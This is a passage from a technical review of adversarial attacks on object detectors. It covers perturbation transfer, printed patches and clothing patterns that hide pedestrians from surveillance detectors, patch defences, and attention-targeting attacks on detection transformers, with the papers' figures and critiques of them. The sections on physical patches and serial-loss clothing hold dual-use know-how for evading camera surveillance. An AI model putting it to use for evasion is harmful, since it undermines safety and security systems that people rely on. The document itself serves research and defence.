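Xie and colleagues then tried each perturbation on the other detectors, and on R-FCN, a stronger two-stage detector with a 101-layer ResNet as its backbone. The table gives mAP, with the training years in brackets:

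| Computed on | ZFNet (07) | ZFNet (07+12) | VGG-16 (07) | VGG-16 (07+12) | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet (07) | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet (07+12) | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 (07) | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 (07+12) | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |

The attack was weaker against a detector trained on different data and had little effect on one with a different backbone. Perturbations generated on the first ZFNet detector lowered the second ZFNet detector's score from 61.07 to 22.15, but lowered the score of a VGG-16 detector trained on the same images as the first only from 69.14 to 66.01.

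The two training sets in each pair overlap, which might have made transfer look easier than it is. Xie and colleagues checked this with a ZFNet detector trained on entirely separate pictures. The attack still cut its mAP from 56.03 to 25.40, so the overlap can't explain much of the transfer.

Sharing a backbone even mattered more than sharing a task. On a smaller set of images, perturbations computed on a VGG-16 segmentation network cut the VGG-16 detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while perturbations from the ZFNet detector cut it only to 66.63.

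Later tests show that a shared backbone is not enough for perturbations to transfer between detectors. When Chow and colleagues computed perturbations on a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN, its mAP fell from 67.37 to 3.56, while two VGG-16 versions of SSD, a one-stage detector, each lost less than 1.5 points. In *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), Faster R-CNN similarly fell from 71 to 5, while SSD fell from 74 to 72 and three versions of CenterNet, another one-stage detector, lost 2 to 7 points.

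Picture size may explain part of this. The smaller SSD takes pictures of 300 by 300 pixels, while Chow and colleagues had computed the perturbations at 600 by 600, and resizing blurs such fine changes. When they ran the attacked Faster R-CNN itself at 300 by 300, its mAP recovered to 62.89, against 65.33 with no attack. The smaller SSD's result is therefore weak evidence about its architecture. The larger SSD's result is better evidence because that model takes pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. At 500 by 500, the perturbations still cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 68.00 to 46.58, yet they hardly affected the larger SSD.

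An attacker can exploit a shared backbone more fully by targeting it directly. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) describes an attack with a second loss that scrambles the features the backbone produces. Faster R-CNN's first stage then finds no usable boxes, and SSD fails as well. In tests by Chow and colleagues, this attack cut the smaller SSD's score from 76.11 to 47.08. Its changes were also much easier to see than those of Dense Adversary Generation. On a measure of visual similarity where identical pictures score 1, its pictures scored 0.652, against 0.999 for Dense Adversary Generation.

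### Adding perturbations together

Since a perturbation from one backbone hardly affects another, Xie and colleagues suggested adding them. They assumed that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, meaning that they point at right angles to each other in the space of all possible pixel changes. If r_A fools network A and r_B fools network B, then

f_B(x + r_A) ≈ f_B(x), and so f_B(x + r_A + r_B) ≈ f_B(x + r_B)

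The same holds with A and B exchanged. Each network ignores the part meant for the other, so the sum should fool both.

Adding together the perturbations from the two detectors with more training data left the ZFNet detector at 2.13 and the VGG-16 detector at 4.28, compared with 1.95 and 3.36 when each faced only its own perturbation.

The published sizes allow a rough check of whether the perturbations are at right angles to each other. Four of them, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, had average sizes of 2.4, 1.5, 2.6 and 2.9 thousandths of the brightness range. If they all pointed the same way, their sum would have a size of 9.4. If they were at right angles, it would be 4.8, by Pythagoras' theorem. The reported size is 4.0. The averages come from different sets of pictures, so the match can't be exact, but the perturbations clearly don't point the same way.

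That is less remarkable than it sounds, because a 500 by 375 pixel colour picture consists of 562,500 numbers, and almost any two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

The sum's most useful effect was on R-FCN, which had supplied neither perturbation. Its mAP fell from 78.06 to 67.25, a bigger drop than either perturbation had caused alone. The orthogonality argument doesn't predict this, since it concerns only the two source networks. If R-FCN were indifferent to both perturbations, it would be indifferent to their sum too. The gain must come from the small effect that each one already had. Comparing the separate drops in mAP with the combined one gives:

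| Perturbations added | R-FCN backbone | Separate drops, added | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet and VGG-16 (07) | ResNet-50 | 5.95 | 7.51 |
| ZFNet and VGG-16 (07) | ResNet-101 | 5.46 | 6.50 |
| ZFNet and VGG-16 (07+12) | ResNet-50 | 9.96 | 12.47 |
| ZFNet and VGG-16 (07+12) | ResNet-101 | 8.66 | 10.81 |
| Two detectors and two segmentation networks | ResNet-101 | 19.35 | 15.68 |

Two perturbations together did about a fifth to a quarter more damage than their separate effects would suggest. One likely reason is that a box changes its label only when the true class no longer has the highest score. If the true class leads by 1.0 and each perturbation removes 0.6 of that lead, neither changes the label alone, but the two together do. With four perturbations the extra damage disappeared, although that test used only 110 pictures.

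Adding two perturbations of equal size at right angles produces one 1.41 times as large, so part of the gain may come from size alone. Xie and colleagues shuffled the combined perturbation and found that R-FCN still scored 77.71, which again rules out plain noise as the cause. But they left out an important control, a single perturbation enlarged to the same size, so it remains unclear how much combining perturbations from different sources contributed.

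### Do right angles prevent transfer?

Earlier research on image classifiers gave reason to doubt Xie and colleagues' view that their perturbations transferred poorly between architectures because of orthogonality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the angles between the gradients of five large classifiers and found them all close to right angles. Yet adversarial images computed on one classifier reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, on pictures that all five had originally labelled correctly. They also plotted the borders of the region in which each network gave the right label, and found these borders in similar places. A step across one network's border therefore tended to cross the others' too, even though the gradients at the starting point pointed in very different directions.

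The perturbations in that study were more than fifty times as large as those of Dense Adversary Generation. Liu and colleagues also made much fainter ones, which fooled the network they were made on but didn't transfer well. Dense Adversary Generation stops as soon as every box is misclassified, so its perturbations stay faint and probably move the image only just past one network's decision boundary. Their small size may therefore explain the poor transfer in the table as much as the difference in backbones does.

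The angle between gradients does affect how often attacks transfer in some networks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

*TRS* (2021) helps reconcile these findings by proving that perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if both networks are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the picture changes. In a network that isn't smooth, the gradient can turn as the perturbation grows, so a direction that was harmless at first may become harmful. The proof concerns classifiers, and nobody seems to have measured the smoothness of the 2017 detectors, so it can't establish why their perturbations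 behaved as they did.

Liu and colleagues also used a better way of combining networks than adding finished perturbations. They optimised one perturbation against four classifiers at once, recomputing all four gradients as the picture changed. The fifth classifier, which they had left out, then got at most 6% of the pictures right, and the perturbations were smaller than those computed on single networks. The variety of the networks seems to matter for detectors too. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that a newer attack transferred better when computed on four different kinds of detector than on two.

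### A method that outlived its targets

Few people would now build a detector on ZFNet or VGG-16. Simpler attacks have also overtaken Dense Adversary Generation in some respects. Chow and colleagues compared it with their own method, TOG, which raises the detector's entire training loss, including the errors in the boxes' positions. TOG doesn't work through a list of proposals, so it can also attack one-stage detectors. On Faster R-CNN, TOG took 10 steps and 1.7 seconds per picture, compared with 8 seconds for Dense Adversary Generation, and reduced mAP to 2.64 instead of 3.56. The older method's perturbation was still by far the fainter, with a similarity score of 0.999 compared with 0.862 for TOG.

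Another successor, RAP, attacks the first stage. It lowers the scores that mark boxes as worth examining and distorts the boxes' coordinates, so the second stage receives few useful boxes. Faster R-CNN scored 4.78 under this attack in the same comparison. RAP exploits the fact that the boxes depend on the pixels the attacker is changing, which was a difficulty for Dense Adversary Generation.

Researchers still compare new attacks with Dense Adversary Generation. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compares it and other attacks with its own on detection transformers, which have neither proposals nor NMS. Dense Adversary Generation's perturbations, computed on a different detector, lower the original DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 28.6 and the stronger DINO's from 56.8 to 50.7. The backbone also still affects how well attacks transfer. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based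 Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) used projected gradient descent on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The perturbations cut the score of a segmentation network with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but cut that of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0.

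## Printed patches that hide pedestrians from detectors

Dense Adversary Generation makes faint changes all over a picture, so the attacker needs access to the image file. Someone walking past a security camera controls only what they wear or carry. They can wear a printed patch, which doesn't have to be faint. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, write the altered picture as

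x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M

P is the patch, M is 1 inside the patch's outline and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker is now limited to a certain area, but there is no limit on how much each pixel inside it changes. In a 416 by 416 greyscale picture, a patch 40 pixels wide covers less than 1% of the pixels, but its Euclidean size can reach 40, compared with 13 for a faint perturbation that shifts every pixel by 8/255.

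### Averaging over what the camera might see

The attacker can't know in advance how the patch will look to the camera. Printing alters its colours, the wearer turns and moves away, and the light changes. Attackers therefore average the loss over many pictures and random transformations, much as attackers on speech recognisers averaged over simulated rooms:

minimise over P the average, over pictures x and transformations t, of L( x with t(P) pasted in )

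Each transformation t might rotate the patch, rescale it, change its brightness and add noise. These operations are differentiable, so the gradient passes back through them to the patch. If darkening a pixel helps the attack at one distance and hurts it at another, the two gradients largely cancel, so only details that help under most conditions survive. Many attacks also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur.

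A low average loss doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Suppose a detector reports people above a confidence of 0.5. One patch lowers the wearer's score to 0.1 nearby and 0.6 far away, while another lowers it to 0.4 at both distances. The first has the lower average score, 0.35 against 0.4, but only the second hides the wearer at both distances.

### From stop signs to people

At first it wasn't clear that printed attacks would work on detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs designed to fool a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The classifier had received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign at any size and angle.

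About six months later, *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) contradicted that conclusion by attacking Faster R-CNN with the averaged objective. At each step, the attack ran the detector's first stage to propose boxes, then held those boxes fixed while differentiating the second stage. One of the printed stop signs made the detector report a person in 87% of the indoor tests. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLOv2 by minimising the highest stop-sign probability among the detector's 1,805 candidate boxes. The resulting poster hid the sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The same poster was also tested on Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to compute it, and succeeded in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

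People are harder to hide than stop signs, because they vary in shape, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch for a person to hold in front of their body. They compared three losses on YOLOv2, which gives each box an objectness score, for whether it contains any object, and a separate score for each class:

| Patch | People still detected |
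|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

Patches trained to lower the "person" score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch, trained to minimise the product of the objectness and "person" scores, came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. The patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

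### Clothing that works from frame to frame

Hiding a person in one frame of a video is of little use if the detector finds them in the next. The 2026 paper *AdvSerial* addresses this problem for cameras mounted above head height. Its patch is a pattern tiled over clothes that cover about 85% of the body, a far larger area than a piece of cardboard would cover.

The loss has three parts. One is the confidence of the box that best matches the person, and another penalises sharp contrasts in the pattern. The third, the serial loss, scores a sequence of frames. For each frame t it computes

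Sₜ = σ( β(τ − confidence) )

where τ is the detection threshold and σ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. Sₜ is near 1 if the person is hidden and near 0 if the detector finds them. This also removes the weakness of plain averaging. With β = 20, the two patches in the earlier example score 0.56 and 0.88 on average, so the optimiser prefers the one that works at both distances.

The serial loss then gives each frame a weight that grows with the number of consecutive frames just before it in which the pedestrian was hidden. In its simplest form, if the attack fails only in the last of four frames, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the loss is 4/10 = 0.4. If it fails only in the first, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 1/7 = 0.14. An ordinary average would give 0.25 in both cases. The serial loss therefore penalizes the attack most for a detection that ends a long run of misses.

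Adding the serial loss to a simpler version of the attack raised its success rate on YOLOv5 only slightly, from 82.75% to 85.41%. Adding smoother seams and more varied poses as well raised it to 89.85%. The attack counts as successful when the detector gives no correct box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

The simulated tests put animated, clothed figures in front of roadside backgrounds. A pattern computed on YOLOv2 hid the wearer 89.71% of the time, compared with 69.14% for the best older patch and 16.95% for plain white clothing. The comparison favours the new pattern because it was trained on roadside scenes from the same collection as the test scenes, while the older patches were used as their developers supplied them.

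In trials with clothes printed with an adversarial pattern, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images. It missed 91% of people standing still but 64% of people walking, whose movements fold and cover the pattern. The detector also missed more people in the dark, whatever they wore. In simulated sunshine, it missed 6% of people in ordinary clothes and 29% to 46% of people in adversarial clothes. In simulated night scenes, it missed 31% of people in ordinary clothes and 54% to 79% of people in adversarial clothes.

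The missed detections also disrupted software that relies on a detector to follow people through a video. The failure rate of ByteTrack, which links detections between frames, rose from 8% to 89%. The failure rate of SiamRPN++, which compares each frame with a stored picture of the person, rose only from 5% to 6%.

### Transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN

The patterns transferred well between versions of YOLO. Those computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, but YOLO patterns succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patterns computed on Deformable DETR, a variant of the detection transformer, worked better on YOLO models than YOLO patterns did on Deformable DETR.

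Plain white clothing hid people from Faster R-CNN 5.52% of the time, so the weakest YOLO pattern was no more effective than plain clothing. *AdvSerial* attributes the poor transfer to differences in how the detectors make and learn their predictions, but none of its experiments isolates that cause.

A table in the same paper contradicts the range for Faster R-CNN, which has a maximum of 29.90%. The table lists a 79.24% success rate on that detector for a pattern computed on YOLOv2. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all the percentages in both tests correspond to a whole number divided by 525. The lower range seems more plausible, because a YOLOv2 pattern hid only 36% of people from the newer YOLOv8 and 8% from YOLOv12, and it would be odd for the same pattern to work twice as well on a completely different design. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the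 figures for Faster R-CNN are weak evidence of how well these patterns work on it.

### A patch that seems to transfer better

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Their attack, TriPatch, lowers the average confidence of the "person" boxes and pushes those boxes away from the real person. A third term concerns NMS, the removal of duplicate boxes:

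average over pairs of top-scoring boxes of log(1 + exp(IoU − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

Here τ is the overlap above which NMS removes a box, and cᵢ and cⱼ are the two confidences. Minimising this term reduces the overlap between boxes, although Yan and colleagues intend it to make the boxes eliminate each other. With τ at 0.5, reducing the IoU from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the logarithm from 0.85 to 0.55, and NMS then keeps both boxes. NMS also can't hide a person by itself, because it always keeps the highest-scoring box in a group. The term did strengthen the attack in their tests, perhaps because minimising it also lowers the confidences.

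They measured the results in mAP, treating whatever each detector found in the clean pictures as correct, so every detector starts at 100. The transfer table's header and the accompanying text contradict each other about which detector is being attacked. The text's version is much easier to believe, because the header's would mean that a YOLOv2 patch cuts Faster R-CNN to 1.15, while a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself cuts it only to 28.40. According to the text's version, YOLO patches cut Faster R-CNN to between 32 and 44 on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and Faster R-CNN patches cut YOLO models to between 1 and 37. On COCO, the ranges were 14 to 24 and 4 to 30, respectively.

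A fall of 56 to 68 points in mAP on INRIA can be consistent with a success rate of at most 29.90%, because the two measures don't always move together. If a patch lowers every person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 and creates no false boxes, the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%, yet mAP can stay at 100 because the ranking is still perfect. If everyone is still detected with confidence 0.6 but an equal number of false boxes appear at 0.7, the success rate is zero and mAP falls to about 50. *AdvSerial* reports such a gap for Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines several frames. The clothing raised the share of missed people from 36.01% to 65.84%, while average precision fell only from 59.97 to 51.91.

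The two papers also tested some of the same older patches, which allows a rough comparison of the tests themselves:

| Patch | Success on Faster R-CNN (*AdvSerial*) | mAP lost by Faster R-CNN (Yan and colleagues, INRIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 25.7% | 60.6 |
| T-SEA | 22.9% | 68.8 |
| The paper's own, from YOLO | 3.8% to 29.9% | 55.8 to 67.8 |

In both tests, the new patches did about as well on Faster R-CNN as the old ones. The papers' results therefore probably differ mostly because of their test methods, not because of a better attack. Yan and colleagues pasted flat patches onto photographs, while *AdvSerial* wrapped its patterns around moving bodies seen from above. However, Yan and colleagues may have recomputed the older patches for each detector, whereas *AdvSerial* used only versions computed on YOLOv2.

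Yan and colleagues also don't include a blank patch in their main comparison, so some of the lost mAP may come simply from covering part of the person. They ran their measured trials with printed patches at 0.5 to 1.5 metres. At 30 metres, the far end of the range in *AdvSerial*, the same patch would look a twentieth as wide as at 1.5 metres.

The papers agree that Faster R-CNN is harder to fool than most YOLO models. Thys and colleagues had found the same in 2019, as had Eykholt and colleagues in their outdoor test.

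### Classifier patches and added noise

A patch computed on image classifiers has little effect on a detector. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took ten published patches, which other researchers had optimised against three older classifiers, and pasted them into COCO pictures. They then added random noise of three kinds to the patched pictures. These are the mAP scores:

| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
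|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

The patches alone lowered each detector's score by 3 to 4 points, and a plain square of the same size would also have lowered it somewhat by covering objects. Kumar and Agarwal didn't test noise without a patch, so the table can't support their conclusion from the last column that the combined attack transfers to detectors. YOLOv8 lost 20.82 points under the combined attack and 3.28 with the patch alone. The other 17.54 could come entirely from the noise, or partly from the noise making the patch more effective.

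Their classifier results give some support to the second possibility. Noise raised the patches' success rate on ResNet-50 from 7% to about 30%. This rate seems to count only pictures that received the label the patch was designed to produce, because the classifier's total error rate was much higher. Random noise alone would rarely produce one particular label out of a thousand. The detector test had no target label, though, and noise harms detectors even without patches. Noise therefore probably caused most of the drop, but checking this would require a test on noisy pictures without patches.

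### Defences

Most patch defences try to find the patch and cover or blur it before the detector runs. They often look effective until an attacker takes them into account. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested several under white-box attacks adapted to each defence. All of them protected a Faster R-CNN that had already trained on faint adversarial perturbations. The scores are average precision for people:

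| Added defence | No attack | Held patch | T-shirt patch | Tiled clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| SAC | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| Jedi | 91.16 | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| NAPGuard | 96.07 | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| Spectral masking | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

SAC and NAPGuard are networks trained to locate patches, and Jedi masks areas with unusually irregular detail. All three were designed to find a patch with edges, so they did little better than no added defence against clothing covered in a pattern.

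Spectral masking, Zhang and colleagues' own method, compares the brightness of neighbouring blocks of pixels at several scales and blurs any area where the differences are large. To escape the blurring, an attacker has to keep the patch's contrast low, and the detector's training is meant to handle such faint patterns. In theory this leaves a gap, because a patch can use 17% of the brightness range without triggering the blurring, while the training covered changes of only about 3% in either direction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, patches limited to that 17% cut the score of an ordinary detector with spectral masking to 58.78, but the score of the specially trained one only to 92.71, so the training evidently protects against more than it covered. The defence slightly lowers mAP on ordinary COCO pictures, from 37.4 to 34.9. Its protection is still far from complete, as the scores of 62.04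 and 54.64 show.

NAPGuard's results also depend heavily on the patch. In *AdvSerial*'s test on 525 real images, NAPGuard flagged T-SEA patches in 378 but the new clothing in only one. The new pattern hides the seams between its tiles, which NAPGuard would otherwise detect.

Other patch detectors also depend on the patches they have seen before. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to recognise patched pictures. The best reached 99% accuracy on patches from its training set, but none averaged more than about 80% on unfamiliar patches. Kazoom and colleagues instead retrieve similar examples from a library of known patches and show them to a vision-language model. With four examples, Gemini 2.0 correctly flagged 94% to 98% of pictures from APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, compared with 56% to 63% without examples. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so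 we can learn little about false alarms from these figures.

Training the detector on patches helps only partly, because the attacker can compute new ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of attack and retraining on YOLOv10. Each round of training made the detector more robust, but patches computed against the retrained detector still lowered its accuracy.

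*AdvSerial* suggests mounting cameras at steep angles so that the head and shoulders cover much of the pattern, a defence that needs no training. Its own clothing succeeded almost every time at angles up to 60 degrees, but only 57% of the time when the camera looked almost straight down. However, some older textures still succeeded more than about 75% of the time at that steepest angle because they remained visible on the shoulders.

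## Detection transformers attacked through their attention

Patches computed on YOLO models often fail against detection transformers, which find objects differently. In DETR, the original detection transformer, a convolutional backbone turns the picture into a coarse grid of features. Each grid cell becomes a token, a list of numbers that describes one part of the picture. An encoder then updates the tokens in six rounds, mixing information from all of them into each one. A decoder starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries, and adds information from the tokens to each. Every object query produces one box and one label, usually "no object".

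Many older attacks cannot target DETR directly because it has neither the region proposals that Dense Adversary Generation attacks nor objectness scores to lower. An attacker can craft the perturbation on a convolutional detector instead, but it usually transfers poorly to DETR.

With white-box access, though, an attacker can attack DETR through its class scores. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran projected gradient descent on the classification loss and let each pixel change by at most 10/255. This cut the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.0 to 7.0. They also designed an attack that uses the predictions after every decoder layer, which cut the mAP of the most accurate of their four DETR models from 44.9 to 3.4.

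### What encoder attention does

The encoder mixes the tokens by self-attention. It computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For tokens t and s,

Z_ts = q_t · k_s / √d,  A_ts = exp(Z_ts) / Σᵤ exp(Z_tu),  output_t = Σₛ A_ts v_s

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Z_ts is a raw score for how relevant token s is to token t. The softmax in the middle turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A token on an elephant's ear, for instance, may give most of its weight to other tokens on the elephant. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads.

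DINO, a stronger descendant of DETR, uses deformable attention, which takes less computation because each token attends to only a few points in the image. The network computes the positions and weights of these points from the token's features.

### Aiming at the scores

In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues proposed attacking these weights directly. They run the detector once on the clean picture and select the tokens that lie inside boxes reported with a confidence above 0.5. For each of these tokens they write down a corrupted set of scores, Z*, and then look for a perturbation that produces it:

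minimise the average, over heads and selected tokens t, of (1/S) Σₛ ( Z_ts(x + δ) − Z*_ts )², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

S is the number of tokens. The search takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255. The objective contains no detection loss, so the attacker doesn't need the true labels.

They tried four kinds of corruption. The table applies each to a token that has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three other tokens, and gives the mAP that the real attack left on DETR with ResNet-50 and on DINO with Swin-L, a large transformer backbone:

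| Target | Scores | Weights | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion: all scores equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 2, 3 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak-suppression: peak moved to the lowest | 0, 0, 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: scores shuffled | 1, 0, 3 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.84 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

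Random noise within the same budget left DETR at 39.9 and DINO at 56.2.

The attack optimises the attention scores rather than the weights because the softmax weakens the gradient. If 0.99 of a token's attention weight is already on one other token, raising the score for that other token changes the weight at a rate of only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. When Jayasundara and colleagues optimised the weights instead, dispersion left DETR with 7.96 mAP. Attacking the last encoder layer worked best, while attacking the third left DETR with 7.36 mAP.

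For DINO, the same objective applies to the scores used to compute the sampled points' weights, not to their positions. Earlier attacks on attention had mostly used a visible patch that drew every token's attention to itself. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) does this in both the encoder and the decoder. A single patch has much less influence on deformable attention, because the tokens don't all sample the same locations.

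### How much better is it?

The main competing attack is AFOG, from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025). The "attention" in the title refers to the attack's own map of per-pixel weights rather than the detector's attention. AFOG learns this map along with the perturbation, to concentrate on vulnerable parts of the image. It uses an ordinary detection loss over boxes and labels. A variant, AFOG-V, pushes the detector towards returning no objects, which suits a detector that has a "no object" label.

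Jayasundara and colleagues compared their attack with AFOG at the same budget and number of steps, but left out AFOG-V. Adding it from Yahn and colleagues' results changes the picture:

| Detector and backbone | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
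| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion wins clearly on the two DETR models but loses to AFOG-V on every DINO model. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on Swin-L, by 1.44 to 2.4, and might do so on other backbones, but there are no published results for those. The remaining baselines left DETR with 6.0 to 34.9 mAP. Most of those figures come from older papers with different budgets, and several of the attacks used a different model to compute the perturbation.

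An older result casts more doubt on the need to target attention. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) ran projected gradient descent on the plain classification loss of DN-DETR, another descendant of DETR, in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. Their attack used half the perturbation budget of the new one (4/255) and twice as many steps, and it reduced mAP from 41.4 to 0.1. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a well-tuned ordinary attack may be about as strong as the new one.

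Jayasundara and colleagues also argue that some objects survive earlier attacks because those attacks leave the encoder's attention partly intact. Yahn and colleagues' pictures support only part of this. In one, a point on an elephant loses its association with the rest of the animal by the eighth step of AFOG, although AFOG does not target attention. The attention keeps its structure in the cases where AFOG fails. Nazeri and colleagues also show the highlighted region of an attention map shrinking under two standard attacks. So earlier attacks disrupt attention too when they succeed. All of this evidence consists of a few selected pictures. Nobody measured, for example, the average distance between clean and attacked attention weights over the 5,000 test images.

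Even such a measurement wouldn't settle whether the corrupted attention destroys the detections. The perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, so it changes the features, and hence the values that attention averages, as well as the attention weights. One could separate the two effects by giving the detector a clean picture and overwriting only the attention weights, or by giving it an attacked picture and restoring the clean weights. Without such an experiment, the collapse under all four targets shows that the objective is a good one for an attacker to optimise, but the detections may be collapsing because the attack scrambles the features.

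### Shared backbones and shared tasks

The attention attack transfers fairly well. Perturbations computed on DETR cut DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.19, and those computed on DINO cut DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. However, both models had a ResNet-50 backbone, so their shared reliance on attention may not be the only reason the attack transfers.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested the role of the backbone on a larger scale in their 2026 study of driving scenes. They took six detectors and five instance segmenters, which outline each object as well as labelling it, and ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on each with a budget of 16/255. They then tested every model on every set of 1,000 attacked pictures. These are the mAP scores for seven of the eleven models, with the segmenters in the last two columns and rows:

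| Computed on | Faster R-CNN, R50 | Faster R-CNN, R101 | Faster R-CNN, Swin | RetinaNet, R50 | RetinaNet, PVT | Mask R-CNN, R50 | Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, R50 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, R101 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 18.4 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
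| RetinaNet, R50 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 11.8 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, R50 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 18.2 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

R50 and R101 are ResNets with 50 and 101 layers, and Swin and PVT are transformer backbones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the architecture or the task. The clearest evidence comes from perturbations computed on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone. They reduced the Mask R-CNN segmenter to 3% of its clean score, but reduced a RetinaNet with a PVT backbone only to 25%. The Faster R-CNN rows are a weaker test, because Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added branch for outlines.

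The pattern is much weaker for Swin. Under perturbations from Mask2Former, Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone kept 70% of its score, and Mask R-CNN, which shares only the task, kept 68%. The attack on Mask2Former was also the least effective on its own target, so these perturbations may just have been poor.

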